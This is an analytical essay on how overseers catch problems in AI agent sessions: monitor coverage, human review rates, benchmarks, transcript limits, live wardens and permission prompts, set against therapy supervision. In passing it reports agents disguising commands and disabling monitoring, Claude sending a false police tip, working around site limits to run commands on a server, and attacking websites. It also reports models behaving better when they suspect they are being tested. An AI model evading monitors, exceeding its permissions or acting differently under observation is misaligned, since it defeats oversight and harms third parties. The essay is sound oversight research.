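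To find out, she has to read some sessions that the monitor did not flag. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checking whether an AI company's staff understand the work their systems produce, recommends a similar mixture. Automated signs of risk can select some of the audits, but a share should be chosen at random, or by stratified sampling, which draws separately from each of the organisation's units so that none is missed by chance. This lets auditors follow trends.

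The random share of the audits produces evidence slowly. If 5 percent of the work would fail an audit, the proposal's figures imply that auditors need 14 random audits for an even chance of finding at least one failure, 45 for a 90 percent chance and 90 for a 99 percent chance. In the invented example, the overseer might read 80 flagged sessions and 20 random unflagged ones each week. If she found no problems in the unflagged sessions in the first week, the monitor could still be missing a problem in up to about 14 percent of all unflagged sessions. After 15 such weeks she would have read 300 unflagged sessions, and the upper bound would fall to 1 percent, provided that neither the agent nor the monitor had changed.

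### What professional standards require

Professional standards for counsellors call for recordings but mostly let supervisors decide what to sample. The 2009 standards of CACREP, which accredits counselling courses in the United States, require supervision with audio or video recordings during students' practical placements. Stargell notes that the American Counseling Association's 2014 code of ethics does not require the same for practising counsellors. The Association for Counselor Education and Supervision encourages supervisors to watch videos. In their supervision handbook, Borders and Brown advise watching the whole session, particularly with beginners, and using excerpts only for special purposes such as illustrating a skill.

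The American Association of State Counseling Boards' 2007 model recommends that supervisors regularly review actual sessions, for example one on video at least once a month. A clinician with 30 weekly clients, the average caseload in the study by Dorsey and colleagues, holds about 130 sessions a month. If the supervisor picks each month's tape at random, watches all of it and sees nothing wrong for a year, a problem could still be present in up to 22 percent of the clinician's sessions. If the clinician picks the tapes, a year of clean recordings sets no upper limit on that share.

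## When an AI monitor reads the whole transcript

Overseers sample because people don't have time to read everything. An AI monitor can read all 200 turns of a session, including the one where the agent deleted the wrong folder. A company that runs a monitor over every session may seem to have a complete view.

An overseer can still miss things in three ways. For example, an agent might change a live database that its user wanted left alone. The session may have run on a developer's laptop that the company's monitor doesn't cover. The monitor may have read both the user's warning in turn 12 and the command that changed the database in turn 160 without connecting them. Or the user may have told only a colleague that the database was live, so nothing in the transcript shows that the command was a mistake. A company can close the first gap by monitoring more sessions and narrow the second with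 a better monitor, but it needs information from outside the transcript to address the third.

### Sessions that no monitor reads

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, the sessions in which its staff use agents to write software. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It read everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, and the system passed more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. It caught agents disguising commands to get past monitoring.

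The remaining 0.1 percent came mainly from bespoke or local set-ups. If agents misbehave more often in those set-ups, more than 0.1 percent of the misbehaviour will escape the monitor. Agents can also move work out of the monitor's view. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic has acknowledged simple ways to disable its own monitoring. Claims of near-complete coverage are also limited in scope. Anthropic's assessment applies only to its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI says it monitors frontier models in "most" settings.

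Companies sometimes keep records that nobody reads. In a 2026 letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office wrote that the earliest of several incidents in the company's evaluations happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company then extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

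A monitor can also raise a flag that never reaches a reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off blocking and logging. Flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

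### What reaches a person

People read very few of the sessions that monitors read. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding sessions went to a person. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them after other AI systems have filtered and summarised the flags. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so Anthropic's agents must produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the monitored platform, of which people read about one in every one to two million.

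These ratios don't reveal the miss rate. Most flags may be false alarms, and a good filter would discard those and keep the real problems. To find the miss rate, an overseer has to know what happens to a real problem at each stage:

share of problems caught = share in monitored sessions × share flagged × share kept by the filters × share recognised by people

Suppose a company monitors the sessions that contain 99.9 percent of its problems, and the monitor flags 90 percent of the problems in those sessions. Filters then keep 60 percent of the flagged problems, and people recognise 80 percent of the ones that reach them. The company catches 43 percent of its problems and misses 57 percent. Raising coverage from 99.9 to 100 percent would make almost no difference.

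OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish enough to fill in this formula. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, examines what the two companies disclose about offline monitoring, in which a monitor reviews an agent's actions afterwards, when any harm may already have happened. GovAI knows of no other AI company that has published anything about its offline monitoring.

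Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts researchers have written to include harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flagged ones pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything employees had independently reported. That is reassuring only if employees notice subtle problems. If there were 20 obvious problems and 80 subtle ones, and the employees and the monitor both found only the obvious ones, OpenAI's statement would be true even though the monitor had missed 80 percent of the problems.

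GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those reviewed attacks that reviewers escalate. They should also report how long detection takes and make the attacks resemble what a misaligned model might do. If the attacks are too easy to spot, these figures will look better than they should.

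Human review has been tested the least. Apollo Research has tested monitors from both companies by planting failures in real agent transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues, who work there, know of no published test of the people who review flags. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its summarisation and human review steps. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. The proposed test would probably overstate how well flaws are caught, since people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

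### How AgentMonBench tests a monitor

Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to measure whether a monitor notices decisions that a user would want to check, and whether it can point to the evidence. The benchmark has three parts, with 100 examples each.

In SpecGAP, the monitor gets some software and a document describing what it should do. The researchers deleted four or five requirements from most of the documents. One might be a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which could affect which AI model scores highest in a test. The software still follows the deleted rules, so the monitor has to find choices in the code that the document no longer specifies and suggest questions for the user.

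SilentSwap keeps the document intact and changes five behaviours in the software. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might also accept answers with a similar meaning. All the existing tests still pass. The researchers wrote an extra test for each change and confirmed that it failed with that change and passed without it, even when the other four changes were in place. The monitor never sees these extra tests.

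FeedbackTrace comes closest to overseeing a session. It uses real coding sessions from SWE-chat in which the user objected to a decision the agent had made, such as a clean-up that would delete saved data. The monitor reads the session up to that objection, then has to identify the decision and cite the passages that show it. Human reviewers excluded sessions with a second decision that deserved the same attention, so a monitor should not lose marks for finding a different, equally serious problem.

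Two reviewers independently checked the reference answers and agreed on 92 to 94 percent of them in each part.

The table shows five of the nine measures, averaged across eight models. Each measure runs from 0 to 1. "Plain access" means the monitor read the transcript in order, or searched and read the software's files. "Organised evidence" is a method that Sun and colleagues developed.

| Test | What the score measures | Plain access | Organised evidence | Best single score |
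|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the deleted requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Locating the changed code | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| SilentSwap | Explaining all the changes correctly | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identifying the decision to check | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace | Citing at least one reference passage | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The SpecGAP score is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the monitor's findings that are right) and recall (the share of deleted requirements it finds). A monitor that lists ten findings and correctly identifies three of five deleted requirements has a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.6, for an F1 score of 0.4. The score for locating code measures how closely the lines the monitor picks overlap with the changed lines. For explaining the changes, a monitor gets full marks if it explains all five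 correctly, half marks for four and none for three or fewer, so a score of 0.44 doesn't mean that it explained 44 percent of them correctly.

In FeedbackTrace, a monitor scores 1 for describing the same decision as the reference answer, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. The last row shows that, with plain access to the whole transcript, the average monitor cited none of the one or two reference passages in about half the sessions. It may sometimes have cited other passages that made the same point, but a separate score that gives credit for these was also only 0.49.

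Current monitors might do better than this, because Sun and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or set low, and companies can use stronger models. But the test was easier than real monitoring in one respect, because every FeedbackTrace session contained a decision worth raising. A working monitor must also decide whether there is anything to report. The test can include only decisions that some user noticed, so it provides no evidence about problems that both users and monitors miss.

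### Organising the evidence

Sun and colleagues' method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, reorganises a transcript before the monitor reads it. An ordinary program, which uses no AI model, first gives its own identifier to every paragraph of the agent's replies and to every command together with its result. It then groups what the user asked for, what the agent did and how the agent replied into a single behaviour. It gathers behaviours that belong to the same task, keeps them in their original order and separates the current task from earlier ones. The monitor can trace each item back to its source.

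In the database example, this could place the user's warning and the later command under one task, with much less unrelated text between them. The monitor would still have to recognise that the command conflicts with the warning.

All eight models cited a reference passage more often in FeedbackTrace when they had the organised version, and seven of the eight got better at identifying the decision. The gains were modest, though, and the SilentSwap results suggest this is because organising the evidence helps monitors find the right lines more than it helps them understand what those lines do. In SilentSwap, organising the evidence raised the average score for locating changes by 0.15, but the score for explaining them by only 0.03.

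The kind of structure matters too. Sun and colleagues also tried an existing method, RepoGraph, which maps the functions in a program and the calls between them. Monitors that used it usually did worse than those with plain access.

The researchers also added their method to Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, data reserved for checking a model had leaked into its training and produced an apparent improvement. Codex disclosed the problem only with the added review, and the same was true of the key issue in each of the other four tasks. These cases show that an agent can sometimes find its own omissions when software prompts it to look at the relevant evidence, though five chosen cases can't establish a success rate.

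### Longer transcripts and reading in chunks

Monitors miss more as transcripts grow. Sun and colleagues divided the FeedbackTrace sessions into thirds by length and averaged the results of three models. With plain access, the models cited a reference passage in 67 percent of the shortest sessions but only 42 percent of the longest. Organising the evidence raised the figure for the longest sessions to 53 percent. The researchers compared different sessions, so the longer ones may also have been harder in other ways.

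The median length in the longest group was about 86,000 tokens. Claude typically takes in 126,000 tokens at each step in the TraceLab records, so many real sessions are longer than those in the test.

One response is to split the transcript into chunks and have the monitor read each one separately. A transcript of 900,000 tokens, close to the 99th percentile for Claude in those records, would make 18 chunks of 50,000. Reading each chunk once takes about as many tokens as reading the transcript straight through, and the monitor has less text to handle at a time. But if the user's warning is in the second chunk and the command is in the fifteenth, the monitor never sees both in the same reading.

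The monitor could read every possible pair of chunks, but this quickly becomes expensive:

| Reading plan | Readings | Tokens read | Cost compared with one full reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chunk once | 18 | 0.9 million | 1 |
| Every pair of chunks | 153 | 15.3 million | 17 times |
| Every set of three chunks | 816 | 122.4 million | 136 times |

With n chunks, a monitor that reads every pair reads each chunk n − 1 times. Carrying a summary from each chunk to the next requires less reading, but the monitor then depends on its own partial account of the earlier chunks. The summary may omit a warning that looked unimportant in turn 12. Another option is to attach all the user's messages to every chunk, which adds little text in most coding sessions because users write only a small part of the transcript. That would solve the database example, but it wouldn't help when the evidence lies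 in two of the agent's own actions, such as a deletion in one chunk and an unexpectedly small output file in another.

More readings also produce more false alarms for people to review. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 17 percent of harmless 18-chunk sessions at least once.

Another approach is to select the relevant text first. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* reports that monitors with less information often did better than monitors given all of an agent's reasoning and actions. Having a model extract the relevant parts before judging them reduced this problem, though by different amounts in different settings. But the extraction step could leave out the one passage that mattered.

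Thorough reading is expensive even with AI help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The work took six days on site instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. A company can afford that after a serious incident, but it can't afford to review tens of millions of transcripts a week the same way.

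### Facts the transcript never contained

Some problems leave no trace in the transcript for a monitor to find. Suppose several companies share one AI assistant, and a customer asks it for the delivery address on her account. If the assistant mistakenly gives her an ordinary-looking address from another customer's record, the transcript may look just as it would if the answer were right.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, proves a limit on any reader's balanced accuracy in such cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations that the reader blocks and the share of clean sessions that it approves. A reader that blocks everything, approves everything or decides by coin toss scores 50 percent.

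The proof is short. Let a be the share of clean sessions that a reader approves, and b the share of violations that it approves by mistake. It blocks the remaining 1 − b, so:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (a + 1 − b) = ½ + ½ × (a − b)

To achieve balanced accuracy above 50 percent, the reader must approve clean sessions more often than violations, but it can base its decision only on the transcript. If clean sessions and violations produce the same transcripts with the same frequencies, any reader will approve both at the same rate, however intelligent it is and however long it thinks, and its balanced accuracy will be exactly 50 percent. If one session in a hundred involves a leak, the chance that a given session involves one is still one in a hundred after the reader has read the transcript.

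Most real problems probably leave some evidence. The largest difference between a and b that any reader could achieve is called the total variation distance, or TV. It is 0 when the two kinds of transcript are indistinguishable and 1 when they never overlap. The general limit is:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

For example, if one leak in five gives something that obviously isn't an address and the other leaks look normal, TV is 0.2 and the best possible score is 60 percent. A reader gets this score by blocking the obvious leaks and approving everything else, which catches 20 percent of leaks and approves all clean sessions.

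Xu tested nine models on invented requests for 40 kinds of personal information, each with four equally plausible values. Xu drew two values at random and tossed a coin to decide which belonged to the user, so a leaked value looked no different from a correct one. All nine models scored about 50 percent, as the theorem requires.

Xu then made every leak obvious, such as by having the assistant give a blood type as a delivery address. A 20-line program scored 100 percent, but the models averaged 60.9 percent. This shortfall belongs to the second gap, because the evidence was in the transcript. Adding one sentence telling the monitor to check whether the value was the right kind of thing raised the average from 58.9 to 83.8 percent for the seven models that Xu tested with and without it. The same sentence made no difference when the leaks were indistinguishable.

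The models tested were fairly old, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer ones might well detect the blood type, but they can't do better on the indistinguishable leaks.

Ideally, a monitor would recognise these cases and report that it can't tell. When Xu offered that option, the models chose it only 12.6 percent of the time. One model approved 98 percent of the leaks, and another blocked 81 percent of the clean sessions. So an overseer who receives an approval should ask whether the transcript could have shown the problem.

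Facts can be missing from the transcript of a long session in the same way. In AgentSWE, a monitor could not have told from a session how the work would do on the new cases, because nobody had run them yet. Flattery is another example. If an assistant agrees with a user's opinion, one transcript may not show whether it would have agreed with the opposite opinion too. Xu tested this with claims on which an honest assistant and a flattering one would give the same answer, and monitors that read a single transcript again scored about 50 percent.

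### Adding a second run

To detect flattery, an overseer can ask the same question again with the opposite opinion. For a leak, she can repeat the request after changing the other customer's data. If the answer changes as well, it must have depended on that data. Xu compared four conditions, first in short exchanges and then in 16-turn sessions with tool calls:

| What the monitor had | Short exchange | 16 turns |
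|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| One transcript and an instruction to imagine a second run | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Two real runs | 65.8% | 55.9% |
| Two real runs and a rule for comparing them | 90.0% | 86.3% |

Imagining the second run did not help the models, whose imagined answers matched the real ones only 1.2 percent of the time. They usually repeated the value they had already seen. Real runs helped, but the models also needed to be told what to compare.

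Xu also varied session length from 2 to 64 turns. With one transcript, average balanced accuracy stayed between 49.6 and 50.3 percent, since extra turns unrelated to the leak can't help reveal it. With two runs and the rule, five of the seven models held steady or improved by up to nine points. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points, falling from nearly perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones. Nothing in their short-session results predicted this drop, so an overseer has to test a monitor on sessions as long as those it will read.

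A second run can be hard to compare with the first because AI systems often word the same answer differently, so the overseer must decide which differences count. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested value, they caught 99.7 percent of leaks there but only 1.4 percent of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they looked for any difference, they caught 90.4 percent of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7 percent of clean sessions. One repeat of each condition isn't enough to detect a small difference in behavior. The number of runs needed rises with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many.

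Repeating a long session may also be impractical. Once an agent has changed a live database, a second run starts from different data unless someone has kept a copy. Looking up the missing fact can be easier. When Xu gave six models the user's correct record and a rule for comparing it with the answer, all six scored 100 percent. With the record but not the rule, they averaged 68.2 percent.

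## Watching live and stepping in

A monitor that reads a finished transcript can reveal that an agent deleted the wrong folder, but only after the folder is gone. An overseer who watches the session live may be able to prevent the deletion if she recognises the danger in time and has a way to intervene.

A therapy client may mention near the end of the hour that he has given his dog to his sister, which can be a warning sign of suicide. A supervisor who is watching live can get the trainee to ask about it before the client leaves the room, while one who hears it on a recording three days later can tell the trainee to phone him.

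### What a live overseer can do

Some live overseers only watch. In many training clinics, a supervisor or a group of colleagues can follow a therapy session from the next room through a one-way mirror. Other overseers advise the therapist during the session by phoning the room, speaking through an earpiece or sending messages to a screen. An overseer could also advise the person the worker is serving, which would be awkward in therapy but is easy in a chat window. An overseer may also be able to stop an action before it takes effect.

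| What the overseer does | Example | What still has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Watches | A supervisor sits behind a one-way mirror | Someone acts later on what she saw |
| Advises the worker | A supervisor types messages to the therapist | The worker reads the advice and follows it |
| Advises the person served | A second AI system privately warns a chatbot's user | The user believes a true warning and ignores a false one |
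| Stops an action | Software blocks a command before it runs | The overseer recognises the danger in time |

Advising the worker helps when the worker has overlooked something. A trainee who missed the remark about the dog would probably be glad to have it pointed out. But advice offers little protection against a worker who means to mislead, such as a sales chatbot with hidden instructions to push an expensive product. In that case, the overseer has to warn the customer or block the sale.

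Live observation also has a disadvantage compared with a recording, because the supervisor can't rewind. If she is typing a message when the client mentions his dog, she may miss the remark too.

### The bug-in-the-eye trial

In "bug-in-the-eye" supervision, the supervisor watches through a webcam and types messages to a second monitor in the therapy room, where the therapist can read them whenever he wants. Weck, Jakob and colleagues (2016) compared this method with delayed supervision from video in *The effects of bug-in-the-eye supervision on therapeutic alliance and therapist competence*. They randomly assigned 23 trainee therapists to one of the two methods. The trainees treated 42 patients over 25 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Two raters judged 195 recordings without knowing which supervision each therapist had received.

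The raters judged that therapists under live supervision were more competent and had a stronger therapeutic alliance, the working bond between therapist and patient. Both differences disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how each therapist had done in the first session. The therapists in the live group may have been better from the start, which can easily happen by chance with only 23 people. But if supervisors were already sending messages in the first session, the adjustment might also have removed a real benefit that appeared immediately. Patients' outcomes did not differ between the groups.

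A second analysis of the same trial, *Patients' and therapists' experiences of general change mechanisms* (2018), used questionnaires that patients and therapists filled in after every session. Patients' ratings changed similarly under both kinds of supervision. Therapists under live supervision reported a larger increase in "problem actuation", meaning bringing a patient's problems and the feelings attached to them into the session. This was the only significant difference among eight comparisons. If live supervision had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about a third.

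The trial's registration, Goethe University's *Acceptance and Efficacy of Live Supervision*, lists nondisclosure by supervisees among the planned outcomes. That result would be especially useful to an overseer, since a trainee whose supervisor has watched the session has less to gain from hiding a mistake but may also feel less free to talk. The abstracts of the trial's two papers give findings on alliance and competence but none on nondisclosure.

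Even in the live group, the supervisor would watch only 8 of each therapist's 52 therapy sessions live, or about 15 percent. Under the registered plan, each therapist would treat two patients for 26 sessions each, with 8 supervision sessions held live and 4 based on video. The delayed group would have 12 supervision meetings of 50 minutes, in which therapist and supervisor reviewed selected parts of recordings. The plan also excluded suicidal patients, so the trial could provide little evidence about how well supervisors catch warning signs of suicide.

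Researchers have designed two laboratory trials with psychology students that separate some of these effects. Each student works with a standardised patient, so differences between patients can't explain the results. One trial compares live supervision with repeating the session, to test whether advice adds anything to practice. The other compares live supervision with delayed video supervision, to test whether the timing of the advice matters. Like the comparison of video with verbal report, both trials are about teaching, not detecting mistakes.

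### Warning the user

A second AI system can follow a conversation and warn the user about the assistant. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 people recruited online. Each person talked to a chatbot before making each of four decisions: which of two candidates to hire, how much access to give a coding agent, which strategy to present to a board and which fund to invest in. The chatbot was honest in two of the conversations and had a hidden goal in the other two, such as getting the user to pick the weaker candidate or a fund with high fees.

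In half of the experiment's conditions, the researchers added a "warden", a second model that read the conversation after each of the chatbot's messages. The warden could send the user a private warning or stay silent. It could not see the chatbot's private reasoning or block anything. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash.

The manipulative chatbot got the decision it wanted 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one. The warden lowered the chatbot's success rate by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file access task and 38 in the board task. In the hiring task, the reduction was 19 points and not statistically significant.

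The warden also made people warier of honest chatbots, so they made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, it too often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it treated honest advice to maximise expected returns as suspicious and reinforced some users' wish to avoid losses. The harm in the file access task was smaller than it appears from the numbers, because users who refused access to a folder usually offered to upload the particular files instead.

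Whether such a warden does more good than harm depends on how many chatbots are manipulative. The table applies the study's two averages to 1,000 conversations.

| Share of chatbots that manipulate | Manipulated decisions prevented | Appropriate decisions lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 | 85 |
| 10% | 35 | 77 |
| 20% | 70 | 69 |
| 50% | 175 | 43 |

If a manipulated decision is as harmful as a lost good one, the warden does as much good as harm when about one chatbot in five is manipulative. If only 1 percent are, a manipulated decision would have to be roughly 24 times as harmful as a lost good one for the same balance. That might be true of handing over a home directory full of passwords, but probably not of choosing between two similar candidates. These figures assume that the study's averages hold in other settings, and its four tasks give only a rough idea of whether they do.

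Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations in which language models played the user. Wardens cut successful manipulation from 34.7 to 12.3 percent, but reduced the success of honest assistants by 14.8 percentage points. How capable the warden was made little difference. Manipulators succeeded in 13.5 percent of conversations with a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and in 10.8 percent with one as capable as the manipulator. Telling the simulated user to be sceptical also worked fairly well, although several wardens did better.

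These results are encouraging for overseers who have to rely on weaker models. But the human conversations lasted only 9 to 11 turns, and the researchers don't yet know how much of the protection came from the warden's advice and how much from its presence alone. A user who gets a false warning every day for months may stop reading the warnings.

### When timing decides the matter

Discovering a problem late is often good enough. If an agent makes a poor edit to a file under version control, its user can restore the old version a week later. A payment, a published password or a message to a stranger is much harder to take back, and an overseer who learns of the problem afterwards can only limit the damage.

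On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page had a tip form, where the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene.

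According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of the perpetrator. Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they heard about it on 7 October, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. If Anthropic had reviewed the session the next morning, it could have warned the police 80 days sooner, but only a check before the model submitted the tip could have prevented it.

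A live overseer who compared each action with Anthropic's list of prohibitions might still have approved the tip. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, sharing personal data and sending anything destructive, but had not barred it from submitting forms. To stop the tip, the overseer would have needed to recognise that the form belonged to a real police force and that the statement was invented.

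Anthropic disclosed the police tip in an October 2026 report on unintended actions by its models on real websites. The report attributes most of these actions to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. Bot Mutiny reports that in one case Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's website. It found a script on the server that returned any file on request, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and then ran commands on the server. An overseer following this session would have had several chances to intervene before the last and most serious step, compared with one chance in the case of the police tip.

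Anthropic says these actions had minimal real-world impact. It has since built tooling that, in its own tests, blocked every case in the report. That is a useful minimum, but the developers already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how well the tooling will recognise new ones. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outside websites even from actions that no monitor would recognise, but it prevents Anthropic from testing how its models behave on the live web.

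A live overseer will sometimes lack a crucial fact. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. A monitor that relied on the transcript would have read the same false statement about the simulation. To stop these attacks, it would have had to check the network connection. Anthropic later built a classifier that does this. When it detects an attempt to escape a test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

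### People who approve each action

Coding agents often ask their users for permission before they run a command. These requests are in principle a strong form of live oversight, because nothing happens until a person agrees, but users approve almost all of them. Claude Code users approved 93 percent of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

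Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

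Testers' attention also seemed to decline. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An overseer who relies on permission requests to protect a long session would therefore have the least protection towards the end. Part of the decline may be because testers who got through 50 requests were quicker to click from the start.

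The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why an automated check would replace permission requests by default. But the testers missed 86 percent of dangerous commands, so ordinary users could do much better and still miss most of them.

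People pay more attention when an agent asks about a whole plan. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Plans are easier to judge against what the user wanted, and they come up less often. But users may reject many of them because they want a different approach, so the rejections don't show that users would notice a dangerous step inside a plan.

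By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission request, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests turned off.

### An automated check before each action

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses an AI classifier to judge risky actions before they run. Reading files and editing code within the project need no check. A fast filter checks most other actions and flags any that might be dangerous. The classifier then reasons more carefully about each flagged action and either allows or blocks it.

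The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. This partial view worked better than a fuller one in tests. But if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

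In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so having both check every command would have raised the total only to 943. Auto mode's performance did not decline as sessions got longer.

Real mistakes are harder to catch than clearly dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

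The same tests show what a second stage of checking gains and loses:

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then careful reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The average session in SWE-chat has 111 tool calls. Used alone, the fast filter would wrongly block about nine of them if it checked every call and all were harmless. With the second stage added, about a third of such sessions would have at least one false block. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

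Among sessions from ordinary use that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

### Time and interruptions

A supervisor can skip through a recording, but watching a 50-minute session live takes 50 minutes, at a time that suits the client. She may spend most of that time watching competent work. Automated checks can run on every action as it happens, which makes constant live observation practical for AI sessions, as it never was for therapy.

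Interruptions also have drawbacks. A therapist who reads a message on a screen briefly pays less attention to her client. A coding agent that asks for permission may sit idle until its user returns. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans propose about 25 percent more code changes, though people who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway.

Stepping in also makes it harder to judge the worker. If the trainee asks about the dog because a message told her to, the client is safer, but her supervisor hasn't learned whether she would have asked on her own. Similarly, if an agent finishes without damage after the check blocked four of its commands, that result is evidence about the agent and the check together. The record of blocked commands is better evidence about the agent alone.

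When an action is blocked, an agent may look for another way to do it. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands over to a person or stops. This limit is sensible because many of the actions in Anthropic's October report began when a model met a restriction.

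### Behaviour that changes under observation

A trainee who knows her supervisor is behind the mirror may prepare more carefully or avoid a technique she finds difficult. The bug-in-the-eye trial can't show how large this effect is, because the researchers recorded therapists in both groups. If people work differently when someone watches, even an accurate view of one session in seven may give a supervisor a misleading impression of the other six.

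AI systems sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *I think you're testing me* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the police tip, did too. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results from one set of tests, which tempted the model to commit blackmail and other crimes. The model so often remarked that it was being tested that Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in these scenarios to reflect what it would do in real life.

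A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. According to Upstox, an Indian brokerage that also publishes news, Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally met safety expectations better when it suspected it was under scrutiny. Anthropic did not think this kept the company from learning about important problems, partly because it also studied the model's internal workings and its behaviour in real use.

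An agent that behaves differently when it detects an observer could distort an overseer's estimate. Suppose an agent skips required tests in 2 percent of sessions when it detects an observer and in 10 percent otherwise. If an overseer watches a fifth of all sessions and the agent detects her each time, she will see a rate of 2 percent, while the true rate across all sessions is 8.4 percent. Watching more sessions in the same way would make her estimate more precise without correcting it.

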